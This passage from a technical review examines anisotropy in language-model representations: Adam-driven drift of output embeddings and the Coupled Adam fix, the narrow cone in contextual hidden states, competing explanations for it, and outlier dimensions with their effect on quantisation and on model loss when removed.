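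The divisors differ because $v_i$ is roughly proportional to how often token $i$ occurs. The squared gradient is $(1-p_i)^2h^2$ at positions where token $i$ is correct and $p_i^2h^2$ everywhere else. The number of positions where the token is correct is proportional to its frequency, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the average of $(1-p_i)^2$ at those positions had no linear relation to frequency. At all other positions, the average of $p_i^2$ grew in proportion to frequency. Both contributions therefore scale with frequency, and a linear fit of measured $v_i$ against frequency had an average $R^2$ of 0.85. Because Adam divides by the square root of $v_i$, its steps for a token 10,000 times rarer than another are 100 times larger relative to the gradients.

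A vocabulary of three tokens makes the effect visible. Let "the", "cat" and "quark" occur in the ratio 100 : 25 : 1, and let the hidden state be the same vector $h$ at every position. An untrained model gives each token a probability of 1/3, so the average push on a token is its frequency minus 1/3, in units of $h$. The divisors are the square roots of 100, 25 and 1. (They borrow the proportionality from a full-sized vocabulary, since it would not hold so early with only three tokens.)

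| Token | Frequency | Average push (gradient descent) | Adam's divisor | Adam's step | Step with a shared divisor of 6.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 79.4% | +0.460 | 10 | +0.046 | +0.071 |
| cat | 19.8% | −0.135 | 5 | −0.027 | −0.021 |
| quark | 0.8% | −0.325 | 1 | −0.325 | −0.050 |
| Sum | 100% | 0 | | −0.306 | 0 |

Under Adam the mean moves by about −0.10$h$ per step, almost entirely because of "quark". The untrained model overestimates the probability of rare tokens, so training pushes their embeddings away from $h$, and Adam magnifies these pushes in particular. Gao and colleagues were therefore right to suspect rare tokens, but the optimiser turns the pushes into a collective drift.

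In the example, the drift stops once the predicted probabilities match the frequencies. In a real model, hidden states vary and keep changing, and the mean embedding is farther from the origin after longer training. In Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's models with 125 million parameters, the mean embedding had a length of 1.10 after 5 billion training tokens and 2.14 after 20 billion. The derivation shows only that the mean can move under Adam but stays fixed under gradient descent, and does not predict how far it moves.

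### Coupled Adam

The last column of the table shows Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's correction, Coupled Adam. It replaces each embedding's second moment with the average over the vocabulary, here (100 + 25 + 1)/3 = 42, whose square root is 6.48. All tokens then have the same divisor, so the steps sum to zero again. The model's other parameters still use ordinary Adam.

The table below compares the two optimisers. Word similarity is 100 times the correlation between the cosines of word pairs and human similarity ratings. Accuracy is an average over standard language-understanding tests.

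| Parameters, training tokens | Partition score | Mean-norm ratio | Word similarity | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M, 5B | 0.31 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.01 | 15 → 55 | 3.14 → 3.12 | 34.0% → 33.9% |
| 125M, 20B | 0.10 → 0.83 | 0.82 → 0.03 | 5 → 57 | 3.03 → 2.97 | 34.6% → 35.0% |
| 1.3B, 26B | 0.50 → 0.96 | 0.45 → 0.03 | 53 → 66 | 2.433 → 2.448 | 40.2% → 39.6% |
| 2.6B, 52B | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.40 → 0.06 | 55 → 66 | 2.257 → 2.273 | 45.1% → 44.1% |
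| 2.6B, 210B | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 54 → 67 | 2.131 → 2.129 | 49.0% → 49.2% |

Coupled Adam's geometric effect is large and appears in every run. It also reversed the relation between token frequency and embedding length. With ordinary Adam, frequent tokens had shorter embeddings than rare ones (a correlation of −0.54 in the smallest run), as one would expect if rare tokens drift furthest. With Coupled Adam, frequent tokens had the longer embeddings (0.87).

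Coupled Adam's benefit to model performance is much less clear. Accuracy improved significantly in only three of the nine small-scale settings, none of which used 5 billion training tokens. The two larger models had worse loss and accuracy when trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suggest that this was because larger batches meant fewer update steps. With four times as much data, Coupled Adam improved accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. However, each of these larger runs was done only once, and accuracy often varied by more than that between repeated runs of the small models.

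Subtracting the mean after ordinary training might recover part of the gain in word similarity, because the offset distorts raw cosines.

To test this explanation further, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained only the embeddings of the 125M model with gradient descent and momentum. The mean-norm ratio stayed between 0.01 and 0.02, as the derivation predicts. This required a learning rate 300 to 400 times higher. After 20 billion tokens, the loss was slightly better than with ordinary Adam but worse than with Coupled Adam (3.00 against 2.97).

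The other experiment varied the step size of Coupled Adam. As the step size increased, the partition score fell from 0.97 to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99 and the mean-norm ratio never exceeded 0.06. Larger steps produced longer embeddings, and the partition score depends on their scale. A score near zero can therefore occur without a large shared offset or a worse model.

### An offset that the softmax ignores

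*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) analyzes how the offset affects the logits. If $\mu$ is the mean output embedding, the average logit is $\mu\cdot h$. Subtracting $\mu$ from every output embedding lowers all the logits at a position by this amount. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so the predictions, loss and gradients don't change.

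This weakens the original concern that a narrow cone limits what the output layer can express, at least for the shared offset. It also means centring the output embeddings cannot by itself explain a lower loss under Coupled Adam. Coupled Adam changes the learning speed of rare tokens relative to frequent ones, and with weight tying it changes the input vectors too. Either change could affect the loss.

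The offset can still cause harmful rounding errors. If one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have logits of 128, the first should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers the probability to 0.091. Such errors grow with the size of the logits and can make training diverge.

Stollenwerk and colleagues propose two ways to keep the output embeddings centred. One subtracts $\mu$ after every training step, and the other adds a small multiple of $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ to the loss. They tested both on models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, and measured how far the loss exceeded its best value on average. Without weight tying, this excess was 0.31 to 0.51 for models trained without a remedy and 0.03 to 0.06 with either form of centring. It was 0.03 to 0.24 with z-loss, the most common existing remedy, which penalises the logarithm of the softmax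 denominator. Squashing the logits into a fixed range worked about as well as centring.

Stollenwerk and colleagues report the same pattern for tied embeddings. But when embeddings are tied, subtracting the mean also removes it from every input vector, so the model as a whole is no longer exactly invariant to the subtraction.

### Weight tying and the input side

The derivation covers only gradients that arrive through the output layer. An input embedding receives a gradient through the rest of the network when its token occurs in the text, and those gradients need not sum to zero. This could be why the mean-norm ratio still reached 0.14 in the largest Coupled Adam run. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that weight tying is the cause but did not test this.

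Tying also seems to carry the output drift into the input table. According to a summary in *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026), *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) found that tied matrices resemble the output matrices of comparable untied models more than those models' input matrices, apparently because output gradients dominate early in training. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward weights.

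Shravan's measurements of input embedding tables fit this account. The average cosine was 0.45 in SmolLM2-135M, 0.13 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.06 in Gemma-3-1B, which all tie their input and output embeddings. It was 0.02 in Qwen3-32B and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V3, which do not. The two untied models are also far larger, so tying may not be the only reason for the difference.

Shravan claims that the sixth model, GPT-OSS-120B, is about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model. This factor compares the raw length of the mean embedding, which is 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison leaves out SmolLM2, at 2.18, which would reduce the factor to 10. Raw length also depends on how long the embeddings are in general. The average cosine in GPT-OSS-120B is only 0.05, the fourth highest of the six. If its embeddings are similar in length to one another, the mean-norm ratio is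 about √0.05 ≈ 0.22 and a typical embedding has a length near 100. Its embeddings would then be unusually long but point in a shared direction less than Llama's do. Shravan tentatively attributes the large mean to a big vocabulary, long training and tied embeddings. The paper lists GPT-OSS-120B as having tied embeddings, and part of this explanation depends on whether that is correct.

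## The narrow cone of contextual representations

Every block adds its output to the residual stream, so an offset in the embedding table could grow, shrink or disappear in later layers. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between hidden states at each layer of BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. BERT and GPT-2 are 12-layer transformers. ELMo is an older model with two layers of LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and have no self-attention.

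The text came from SemEval datasets of sentences that people had rated for similarity, and each layer's average used 1,000 randomly sampled words in context. In GPT-2, the average cosine was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. It generally rose with depth in BERT and ELMo too, although it was much higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. The only layer near 0 was ELMo's input layer, which builds each word's vector from its letters without using context. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, and that this is inherent to contextualisation or at least a by-product of it.

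### What "cone" describes

The average cosine between pairs of vectors determines how wide the cone is. If it equals $c$, the average cosine between a vector and the cone's axis is $\sqrt c$. GPT-2's average of 0.6 corresponds to a typical angle of 39° from the axis, so its cone is not very narrow. An average of 0.99 corresponds to 6°.

As with token embeddings, the cone may simply be a round cloud that lies away from the origin. The picture of a cone is also slightly misleading in high dimensions, because nearly all the points in a round cloud are about the same distance from the axis through the origin and the mean. They therefore lie close to the cone's surface, and the region around the axis is almost empty.

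We cannot infer from the cone how the vectors are arranged around their mean, or whether many coordinates or only a few contribute to the mean's offset from the origin.

### Correcting self-similarity for the offset

Ethayarajh's main question was how much a word's vector changes with its context. Self-similarity measures this as the average cosine between the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of one word in $n$ different contexts:

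$$\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)=\frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(x_j,x_k)$$

A high self-similarity suggests that context hardly matters only if random pairs of words in the same layer are much less similar. If a word's self-similarity is 0.95 but random pairs average 0.99, two uses of that word are typically less alike than two unrelated words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random-pair average from the self-similarity. The corrected value fell with depth in all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer it was so low that Ethayarajh called the vectors almost maximally context-specific.

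This correction removes only part of the offset's effect. Self-similarity cannot exceed 1, so the corrected value cannot exceed 1 minus the random-pair average. In a layer where that average is almost 1, the corrected value must be close to 0 or negative, regardless of how the model uses context.

For example, suppose each vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: a shared offset with squared length 900, a part specific to the word with squared length 50, and a part specific to the context with squared length 50. Two uses of the same word have an average cosine of 950/1,000 = 0.95, and two different words have an average of 900/1,000 = 0.90, so the corrected self-similarity is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. This is too low because the offset still adds to the vectors' lengths when the cosines are computed. Subtracting the mean vector first would remove the offset and give the correct value, 50/100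 = 0.5.

The same problem affects Ethayarajh's estimate that a single static vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. Ethayarajh calculated that figure from the squared singular values of the uncentred vectors, again subtracting a baseline from random words. In the example, this method would give about 5%, although the word-specific part makes up half of what remains after removing the offset.

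Comparisons between words in the same layer are safer, because every word has the same baseline. Ethayarajh found that "the", "of" and other stopwords had some of the lowest self-similarities. These words have few meanings, so the variety of contexts a word appears in seems to matter more than its number of meanings.

### Clusters inside the cone

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argued that contextual vectors are locally isotropic. They identified isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved surfaces with few dimensions) among the vectors. When they separated the clusters and centred each one, they found that the space was close to isotropic locally. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* took this as a sign that transformers may already be able to use the full expressive capacity of their space.

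Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) tried something similar in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, using k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres. After centring, BERT and RoBERTa were almost isotropic, but GPT-2 was still far from it. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggested that their result differed from Cai and colleagues' because the earlier study had measured isotropy with cosine similarity.

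This explanation is plausible, because centring alone brings the average cosine of vectors of similar length close to 0. A low average cosine within clusters therefore shows only that the cluster centres accounted for the offset. GPT-2 could still score poorly on a measure that responds to unequal variances.

### Transformers without rare words

If rare tokens push embeddings away from the origin, as the previous section described, they might also cause the cone in the hidden states. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot tested this in *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) by measuring average cosines in models that should be less affected by rare tokens, or that do not process text at all. They extended the work in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024).

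| Type of model | Models | Average cosine between hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Characters or bytes | CharacterBERT, CANINE, MANTa-LM, ByT5 | High in at least one layer of every model, and extremely high in ByT5's decoder |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, Whisper | At least 0.2 in every layer of every model |
| Image transformers | ViT, BEiT, MiT, DeiT | High in some layers, but low throughout ViT and near 0 in MiT |
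| Image models with convolutions | ResNet-50, EfficientNet, CvT, ConvNeXt, VAN | Near 0 in most models; ResNet-50 is the exception |

Rare subwords cannot be the only cause of anisotropy if models without subwords are also anisotropic. However, many of these models have outputs that vary widely in frequency. Some letters and bytes are far rarer than others, Whisper produces text tokens, and HuBERT and BEiT predict entries from learned inventories of sounds and image patches. DeiT is a better test because it learned to classify photographs into a thousand classes of roughly equal size.

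The table also contains evidence against the 2024 title. MiT and CvT are both transformers with an average cosine near 0, though CvT combines convolutions with self-attention, and Godey and colleagues grouped it with the convolutional networks.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether a shared offset explains the high cosines, by correlating each layer's average cosine with the length of its mean vector. They found no significant correlation in several models, including HuBERT, GPT-2 and one size of Whisper, and concluded that anisotropy does not always come with drift. But the length of the mean vector is the wrong quantity for this test, because doubling every vector in a layer doubles that length without changing the cosines. The mean-norm ratio would have avoided this problem. An average cosine well above 0 always implies that the vectors' directions share a component, so these results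 do not demonstrate anisotropy without an offset. The two versions of the study also give opposite interpretations of the image results. The 2023 version links the cosines to drift in some convolutional networks but not in image transformers, while the 2024 version links them to drift in the transformers but generally not in the convolutional networks.

### Queries, keys and sharp attention

Godey and colleagues proposed that self-attention itself causes the anisotropy, because training favours sharp attention, in which a head puts most of its weight on a few tokens. They ran two experiments.

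The first experiment used a single untrained transformer block with BERT's initial settings. Its input was 16 sequences of 512 random token embeddings, with the same vector $b$ added to every embedding. At every length of $b$ tested, the output had a slightly higher average cosine than the input. This is probably because each attention head takes a weighted average of value vectors, which preserves the component they share and partly cancels the rest. For example, replacing single points from cloud A with averages of ten independent points raises the average cosine from 0.90 to 0.99. The effect is weaker in a transformer because the block adds this average to the original vector.

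A longer $b$ also made attention sharper, although the effect was small when $b$ was short. This may be because BERT normalises after each block, so $b$ reaches the queries and keys at full size. Most recent models normalise before each block, so a very long $b$ would shrink the differences between tokens and should eventually flatten an untrained head's attention.

The second experiment followed queries and keys through training, using checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models trained from different random seeds. At each checkpoint, Godey and colleagues ran 128 text samples through the model and calculated the average query $\bar q$ and the average key $\bar k$ of every head. In almost all heads, the two became strongly aligned. The cosine between them rose in the first layers and became negative in the last ones. Queries and keys have 64 coordinates, so random vectors would typically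 have a cosine of only about 0.125 in magnitude. Attention also became sharper in every layer during training. Other seeds gave similar results.

Godey and colleagues argued that alignment makes the dot products larger and so helps attention become sharp. The step from larger dot products to sharper attention does not hold for the averages themselves. If we write the key of token $j$ as $k_j=\bar k+k'_j$ and the query of token $i$ as $q_i=\bar q+q'_i$, the attention score is

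$$q_i\cdot k_j = q_i\cdot\bar k+\bar q\cdot k'_j+q'_i\cdot k'_j$$

The term $q_i\cdot\bar k$ is the same for every token that $i$ can attend to, so it cancels in the softmax. The average key therefore has no effect on the attention weights, whether or not it aligns with the average query. The average query can sharpen attention through the term $\bar q\cdot k'_j$, which makes a head favour the same tokens whatever the current query is. The observed alignment may be a side effect of training the keys to differ along $\bar q$, but the experiment did not test this.

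Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they did not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropic queries and keys.

### Counterexamples in the Pythia models

Machina and Mercer (2024) replied in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. Their counterexamples are the larger models in Pythia, a family of open language models with public training checkpoints. They call embeddings isotropic if they are uniformly distributed around the origin, so a shared offset would count as anisotropy. They attribute these models' isotropy to the final LayerNorm, whose learned parameters favour it. A LayerNorm's learned bias can cancel a shared offset, though the residual stream before it may still have one.

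Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, reached a different conclusion about one Pythia model, but used a different measure. They centred the hidden states, which removes any offset, and calculated the first principal component's share of the variance. In Pythia-2.8B and Bloom-3B, this share grew during training and then levelled off. A model can have no offset at its output and still have very uneven variances in its middle layers.

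How anisotropy changes across layers also depends on the measure. Razzhigaev and colleagues compared encoders, which read a text in both directions, with decoders, which use only the preceding tokens. PC1's share of the variance was fairly constant across the layers of the encoders BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. In decoders, including GPT-2, OPT, Falcon and Llama 2, it peaked in the middle layers, whereas Ethayarajh's average cosine for GPT-2 was highest in the last layer. These results are compatible because PC1's share measures the spread around the mean, while the average cosine measures the position of the mean.

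The peak may be weak evidence about ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the first token of each text can produce nearly all of PC1's share of the variance. Razzhigaev and colleagues don't mention excluding such tokens.

They also estimated the vectors' intrinsic dimension, $d$, by dividing each vector's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In $d$ dimensions, the chance that this ratio exceeds 2 is $2^{-d}$, which is one half on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The distribution of ratios therefore gives an estimate of $d$. Averaged over layers, the estimate rose sharply early in training and later declined. PC1's share of the variance followed a different course, so a growing share does not mean that the vectors are collapsing onto a line. One direction can gain variance while the arrangement of close neighbours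 becomes more complex.

### A 2026 account based on gradients

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) suggest that anisotropy arises because syntax favours a representation with few dimensions and training then amplifies those dimensions.

The argument assumes that the vectors around a typical example lie near a smooth curved surface. A step of length $t$ along the surface changes the vector by about $t$ in directions tangent to the surface at the starting point. Curvature adds a deviation perpendicular to these directions and proportional to $t^2$, so a step of 0.1 gives a deviation of order 0.01. The gradient of a weight matrix is the sum, over tokens, of an error signal multiplied by the input vector, so training changes the weights mostly along the tangent directions. The model then relies more on those directions, which strengthens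 later gradients along them.

The account depends on $t$ being small, and Bernas and colleagues argue that it is small for frequent tokens. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens moved less between checkpoints than those of rare tokens, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the token's average position. In EuroBERT, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger.

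They then tested ten models. For selected tokens, they found the main directions of variation in activations from the first 30% of training and used these as a substitute for the tangent directions. The gradients were usually much stronger along these directions than along an equal number of perpendicular ones. At the middle layer of EuroBERT-610M, the ratio was 21 early in training and 2.3 late. Removing the main directions usually also made the gradients more isotropic, as measured by IsoScore*.

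These results do not clearly distinguish the theory from simpler explanations. The input vector is a factor in the gradient, so directions in which the inputs vary strongly tend to have strong gradients even if no curved surface exists. The tests also do not separate syntax from other sources of variation. And because Bernas and colleagues subtract the average activation before calculating these gradients, their tests concern uneven variances and cannot explain the high average cosine that Ethayarajh measured.

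### Near-identical directions without attention

Mamba is a language model without attention. It reads a text token by token and keeps a running state $h_t$, which it updates from the input $u_t$ and converts into an output $y_t$:

$$h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t u_t\qquad\qquad y_t=C_t h_t$$

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, report an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between the raw states of Mamba-130M for different sentences. Their results table gives 0.9992 for the final state.

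In the same table, RoBERTa, a transformer of similar size, had an average cosine between sentence vectors that was nearly as high, at 0.984 or 0.9985 depending on how Wagh and Singh extracted the vectors. The figures for Mamba's outputs are harder to interpret because, when the outputs were averaged over all tokens of a sentence, the cosine was 0.9966 in the table but only 0.453 in a separate comparison of ten unrelated sentences. The paper does not explain this gap.

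Wagh and Singh describe the raw states as having collapsed. A small classifier given these states assigned all 1,043 sentences of a grammaticality test to the majority class. But a classifier using the same kind of state reached 79% accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment test with two classes of nearly equal size, so the small differences between the states must still carry information.

Wagh and Singh suspect that the state decays slowly while $B_t$ keeps pushing it in roughly the same direction. They did not test this, and they studied only one model.

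### Which causes the evidence can exclude

| Evidence | What it excludes | What it cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| High average cosine in ELMo and Mamba | That only self-attention can produce it | That self-attention contributes in transformers |
| High average cosine in speech and image transformers | That rare subwords are the only cause | Uneven output frequencies in some of these models; embedding drift in text models |
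| MiT, CvT and the larger Pythia models | That every transformer must end up with a strong offset | Any particular cause in the models that do have one |
| Untrained block with an added vector | That a block raises the average cosine only after training | That training produces most of the offset |
| MultiBERT's queries and keys | Chance as the source of the alignment | That sharp attention causes the drift, the reverse, or a common cause |
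| PC1's share by layer and checkpoint | A single layer profile for all forms of anisotropy | A few extreme tokens as the source of the peak |
| Gradients along the main directions | Gradients of equal strength in every direction | Ordinary variation in the inputs as the reason; any cause of the mean offset |

Most of this evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways at once. Coupled Adam would allow a more direct test, because it keeps the output embeddings near the origin without changing the architecture or the data. If hidden states had the same average cosine similarity under Coupled Adam as under ordinary Adam, drift in the output embeddings could not be the main cause of their anisotropy.

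## Outlier dimensions: where they come from and what they carry

In BERT and RoBERTa, one or two coordinates hold most of the shared offset. When Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, 2020) set these coordinates to zero in every hidden state, the vectors became close to isotropic as measured by average cosine. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (*BERT Busters*, 2021) independently discovered outlier dimensions when they deleted a few parameters from BERT and its predictions became nonsense.

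### Criteria and the coordinates they select

Luo and colleagues looked for coordinates that hold the smallest or largest value of a hidden state. In BERT-base, coordinate 557 had the smallest value in 96.6% of about 3.7 million vectors. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 had the largest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the smallest in 88%.

Kovaleva and colleagues looked at parameters instead. Each layer of BERT ends with a LayerNorm, and they called a coordinate an outlier if, in at least half of the layers, its gain and bias in that LayerNorm were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average. These parameters need not be large. Coordinate 381 of BERT-base qualifies although its gain is the smallest of all 768 in six of the twelve layers.

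*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used the fixed threshold that Sun, Chen and colleagues later applied to Llama 2. It counted a dimension as an outlier only if its values passed the threshold in a minimum share of layers and tokens. Dettmers and colleagues chose those minimums so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would have only one outlier dimension. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) used a relative threshold and examined only the last layer.

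| Study | What it examines | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Hidden states | Smallest or largest value in most vectors | 557 in BERT-base; 77 and 588 in RoBERTa-base |
| Kovaleva and colleagues | LayerNorm parameters | Gain and bias both 3 standard deviations from average in half the layers | 308 and 381 in BERT-base |
| Dettmers and colleagues | Inputs to the attention and feed-forward weights | Magnitude of at least 6 in 25% of layers and for 6% of tokens | 1 to 7 per model |
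| Macocco and colleagues | Last-layer vectors | Median magnitude among the top 1% of all values in the layer | 4 to 38 per model |

The first two studies have no coordinate in common for BERT-base, though both list 77 and 588 for RoBERTa-base. Their criteria may not be the only reason for the BERT-base difference, because they may have used different copies of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two repositories distribute versions of BERT-base whose outliers differ in position and sign.

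The relative threshold of Macocco and colleagues would select some coordinates even in a model without very large values, if the same coordinates were always slightly larger than the rest. However, the coordinates it selected were large, on average at least 8.8 standard deviations above the mean magnitude. The threshold also limits outliers to 2% of the coordinates, since each one must be in the top 1% at least half the time. Most of these last-layer outliers were not outliers in earlier layers, so findings about them may not apply to outliers that persist through the whole model.

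### Dependence on model size

Dettmers and colleagues found outlier dimensions while trying to run models with 8-bit numbers. The usual method scales a vector so that its largest value becomes 127, then rounds every value to a whole number. If one coordinate is 60 and the others lie between −3.5 and 3.5, each rounding step is 60/127 = 0.47, which leaves only 15 levels for the other coordinates. In a model with 13 billion parameters, this kind of rounding raised the perplexity from 12.45 to 16.48. Keeping the outlier dimensions in 16-bit precision brought it back to 12.45.

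LLM.int8() reported a sudden change between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. The share of layers with outliers rose from 62% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 28% to 75%. But the 6-billion-parameter model is EleutherAI's GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model is Meta's, so they differ in training data, software and architecture as well as size. Across Meta's five models, from smallest to largest, the share of layers with outliers was 25%, 64%, 52%, 100% and 100%, so the change could have happened anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Each size is also represented by only one model.

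Dettmers and colleagues also plotted the same data against perplexity, which made the increase look smooth. They concluded that model size is only one of several factors.

Outlier dimensions exist in much smaller models too. In BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values at the outlier coordinates for up to 95% of tokens. In GPT-style models, the values seem to become larger in magnitude and more widespread with scale. The median value of the most common outlier was −16 in Meta's 2.7B model, −40 in the 6.7B model and −58 in the 13B model.

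### Why no coordinate should be special

In theory, as mentioned earlier, one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour. To see why, let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R$ is the identity. Let $W_{\text{in}}$ be any matrix that reads from the stream and $W_{\text{out}}$ any matrix that writes to it. We can then change the model as follows:

$$h \to Rh \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}R^\top \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to R\,W_{\text{out}}$$

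Each block now computes $W_{\text{in}}R^\top R h = W_{\text{in}}h$, as before. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm divides by the same number. RMSNorm's gains scale each coordinate separately, which would break this equivalence, so we first multiply them into $W_{\text{in}}$. The rotated model then makes the same predictions as the original.

This means that a model with a value of 1,000 in one of 4,096 coordinates has an equivalent model in which the vector has the same length but is spread evenly, with about 15.6 in every coordinate. The architecture may allow or even encourage large values along some direction, but it does not favor a direction that lies along a coordinate axis.

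Plain gradient descent doesn't explain why outliers align with individual coordinates either. If we rotate a model's initial weights, the gradients rotate with them, and training follows a rotated copy of the same path. Random initial weights normally favour no direction, so the alignment must come from something that treats coordinates separately.

The obvious candidates are the gains in LayerNorm, the rounding in floating-point arithmetic, and Adam, which gives each parameter its own divisor.

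In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated LayerNorm, floating-point precision and the Adam optimizer as possible causes of outlier dimensions. They confidently ruled out the first two and provisionally attributed the outlier dimensions to Adam.

A gradient with two entries shows how Adam can favour the coordinate axes. On its first step, Adam divides each entry by its own magnitude, so a gradient of (10, 1) produces the step (1, 1). If we rotate the problem by 45°, the gradient becomes (6.4, 7.8), but Adam's step is still (1, 1). Rotated back to the original coordinates, this step is (1.4, 0), which is 45° away from the unrotated step. Gradient descent would have moved in the same direction both times, as measured in the original coordinates.

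*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a LessWrong post, describes a more direct test. The experiment reproduced the outliers in less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor by training a model with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. Replacing Adam with stochastic gradient descent removed the special coordinates from the residual stream. This is good evidence that Adam causes the alignment in a small model, though the result may not carry over fully to large ones. A later post, *Content Based Privilege Transformer Residual Streams*, notes that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah attributed most of the effect to Adam but did not claim a full explanation.

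Adam also explains only why a large direction is concentrated in a few coordinates, not why it becomes large. A model trained with plain gradient descent could still have one very large direction spread over many coordinates. None of the criteria in the table would reliably detect it, but it would distort cosine similarity just as much.

### LayerNorm, positions and frequent tokens

Kovaleva and colleagues traced BERT's outliers to the gains and biases of LayerNorm. To see when the outliers appear, they trained an eight-layer BERT from scratch and saved it every 2,000 steps. Some gains and biases began to diverge from their initial values after about 50,000 steps, roughly when the loss began to fall. By the end of training, the gain and bias of coordinate 417 were both more than three standard deviations from the average. These findings show where BERT stores the outliers, but not why training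 made those parameters unusual.

Luo and colleagues proposed that the outliers come from the position embeddings. BERT adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding, and coordinate 557 already has the lowest value in the vector for the first position. They suggest that LayerNorm, which uses the same parameters for every token, then recreates the outlier at every position. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 has the highest value in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth onwards.

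They tested this by training two RoBERTa models on Wikipedia, one with position embeddings and one without. In the model with position embeddings, coordinate 81 held the largest value in 83% of vectors. The other model had no such coordinate, but its perplexity was 354, compared with 4.3 for the first. RoBERTa has no information about word order without position embeddings, so the second model had learned far less about language. Kovaleva and colleagues found that outliers appear as the loss falls, and Dettmers and colleagues found more of them in models with lower perplexity. The outliers may therefore have been missing because the model performed so poorly.

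In their other test, Luo and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its hidden state. They measured each coordinate's contribution as the absolute value of the coordinate times its weight, and the outliers contributed most. But the classifier had no bias term, and a large, nearly constant coordinate is a good substitute for one. A bias would help even if it contained no information about the token, because sentences vary in length and early positions are therefore more common than late ones.

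Two findings also count against position embeddings as a general cause. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed selected embedding weights in BERT, including position embedding weights, the distortion in later layers remained. GPT-J has six outlier dimensions even though it encodes position by rotating queries and keys, which adds nothing to the residual stream. Position embeddings might still determine which coordinate becomes an outlier in BERT.

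Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, proposed a different cause. In BERT and RoBERTa, the size of the outlier values correlates with how often the token occurs in the pre-training data, and with an attention pattern in which many tokens attend to the special classification token. Puccetti and colleagues describe two types of outlier. Removing the first type does the most damage in the middle layers, where the correlation with frequency is also strongest. The second type matters more towards the final layers, even as its correlation with frequency weakens.

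They concluded that outliers result from very uneven word frequencies rather than from the transformer architecture. The correlation alone does not establish this, since a model could develop outliers for another reason and then use them to store frequency. Changing the word frequencies in the training data would be a stronger test.

The frequency and Adam explanations are compatible. Uneven word frequencies would lead the model to develop a large direction that hardly depends on context, and Adam would make that direction tend to align with an axis. No experiment described here varied both factors, so this combined explanation is a hypothesis.

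### Damage from removing them

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled outliers by setting their LayerNorm gain and bias to zero in every layer. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen coordinates and averaged the results over 1,000 trials. The table shows the loss on masked-word prediction.

| Model | Coordinates removed | Intact model | Random coordinates removed | Outliers removed |
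|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

RoBERTa's increase of 5.86 multiplies its perplexity by about 350, although the change affects only 48 parameters.

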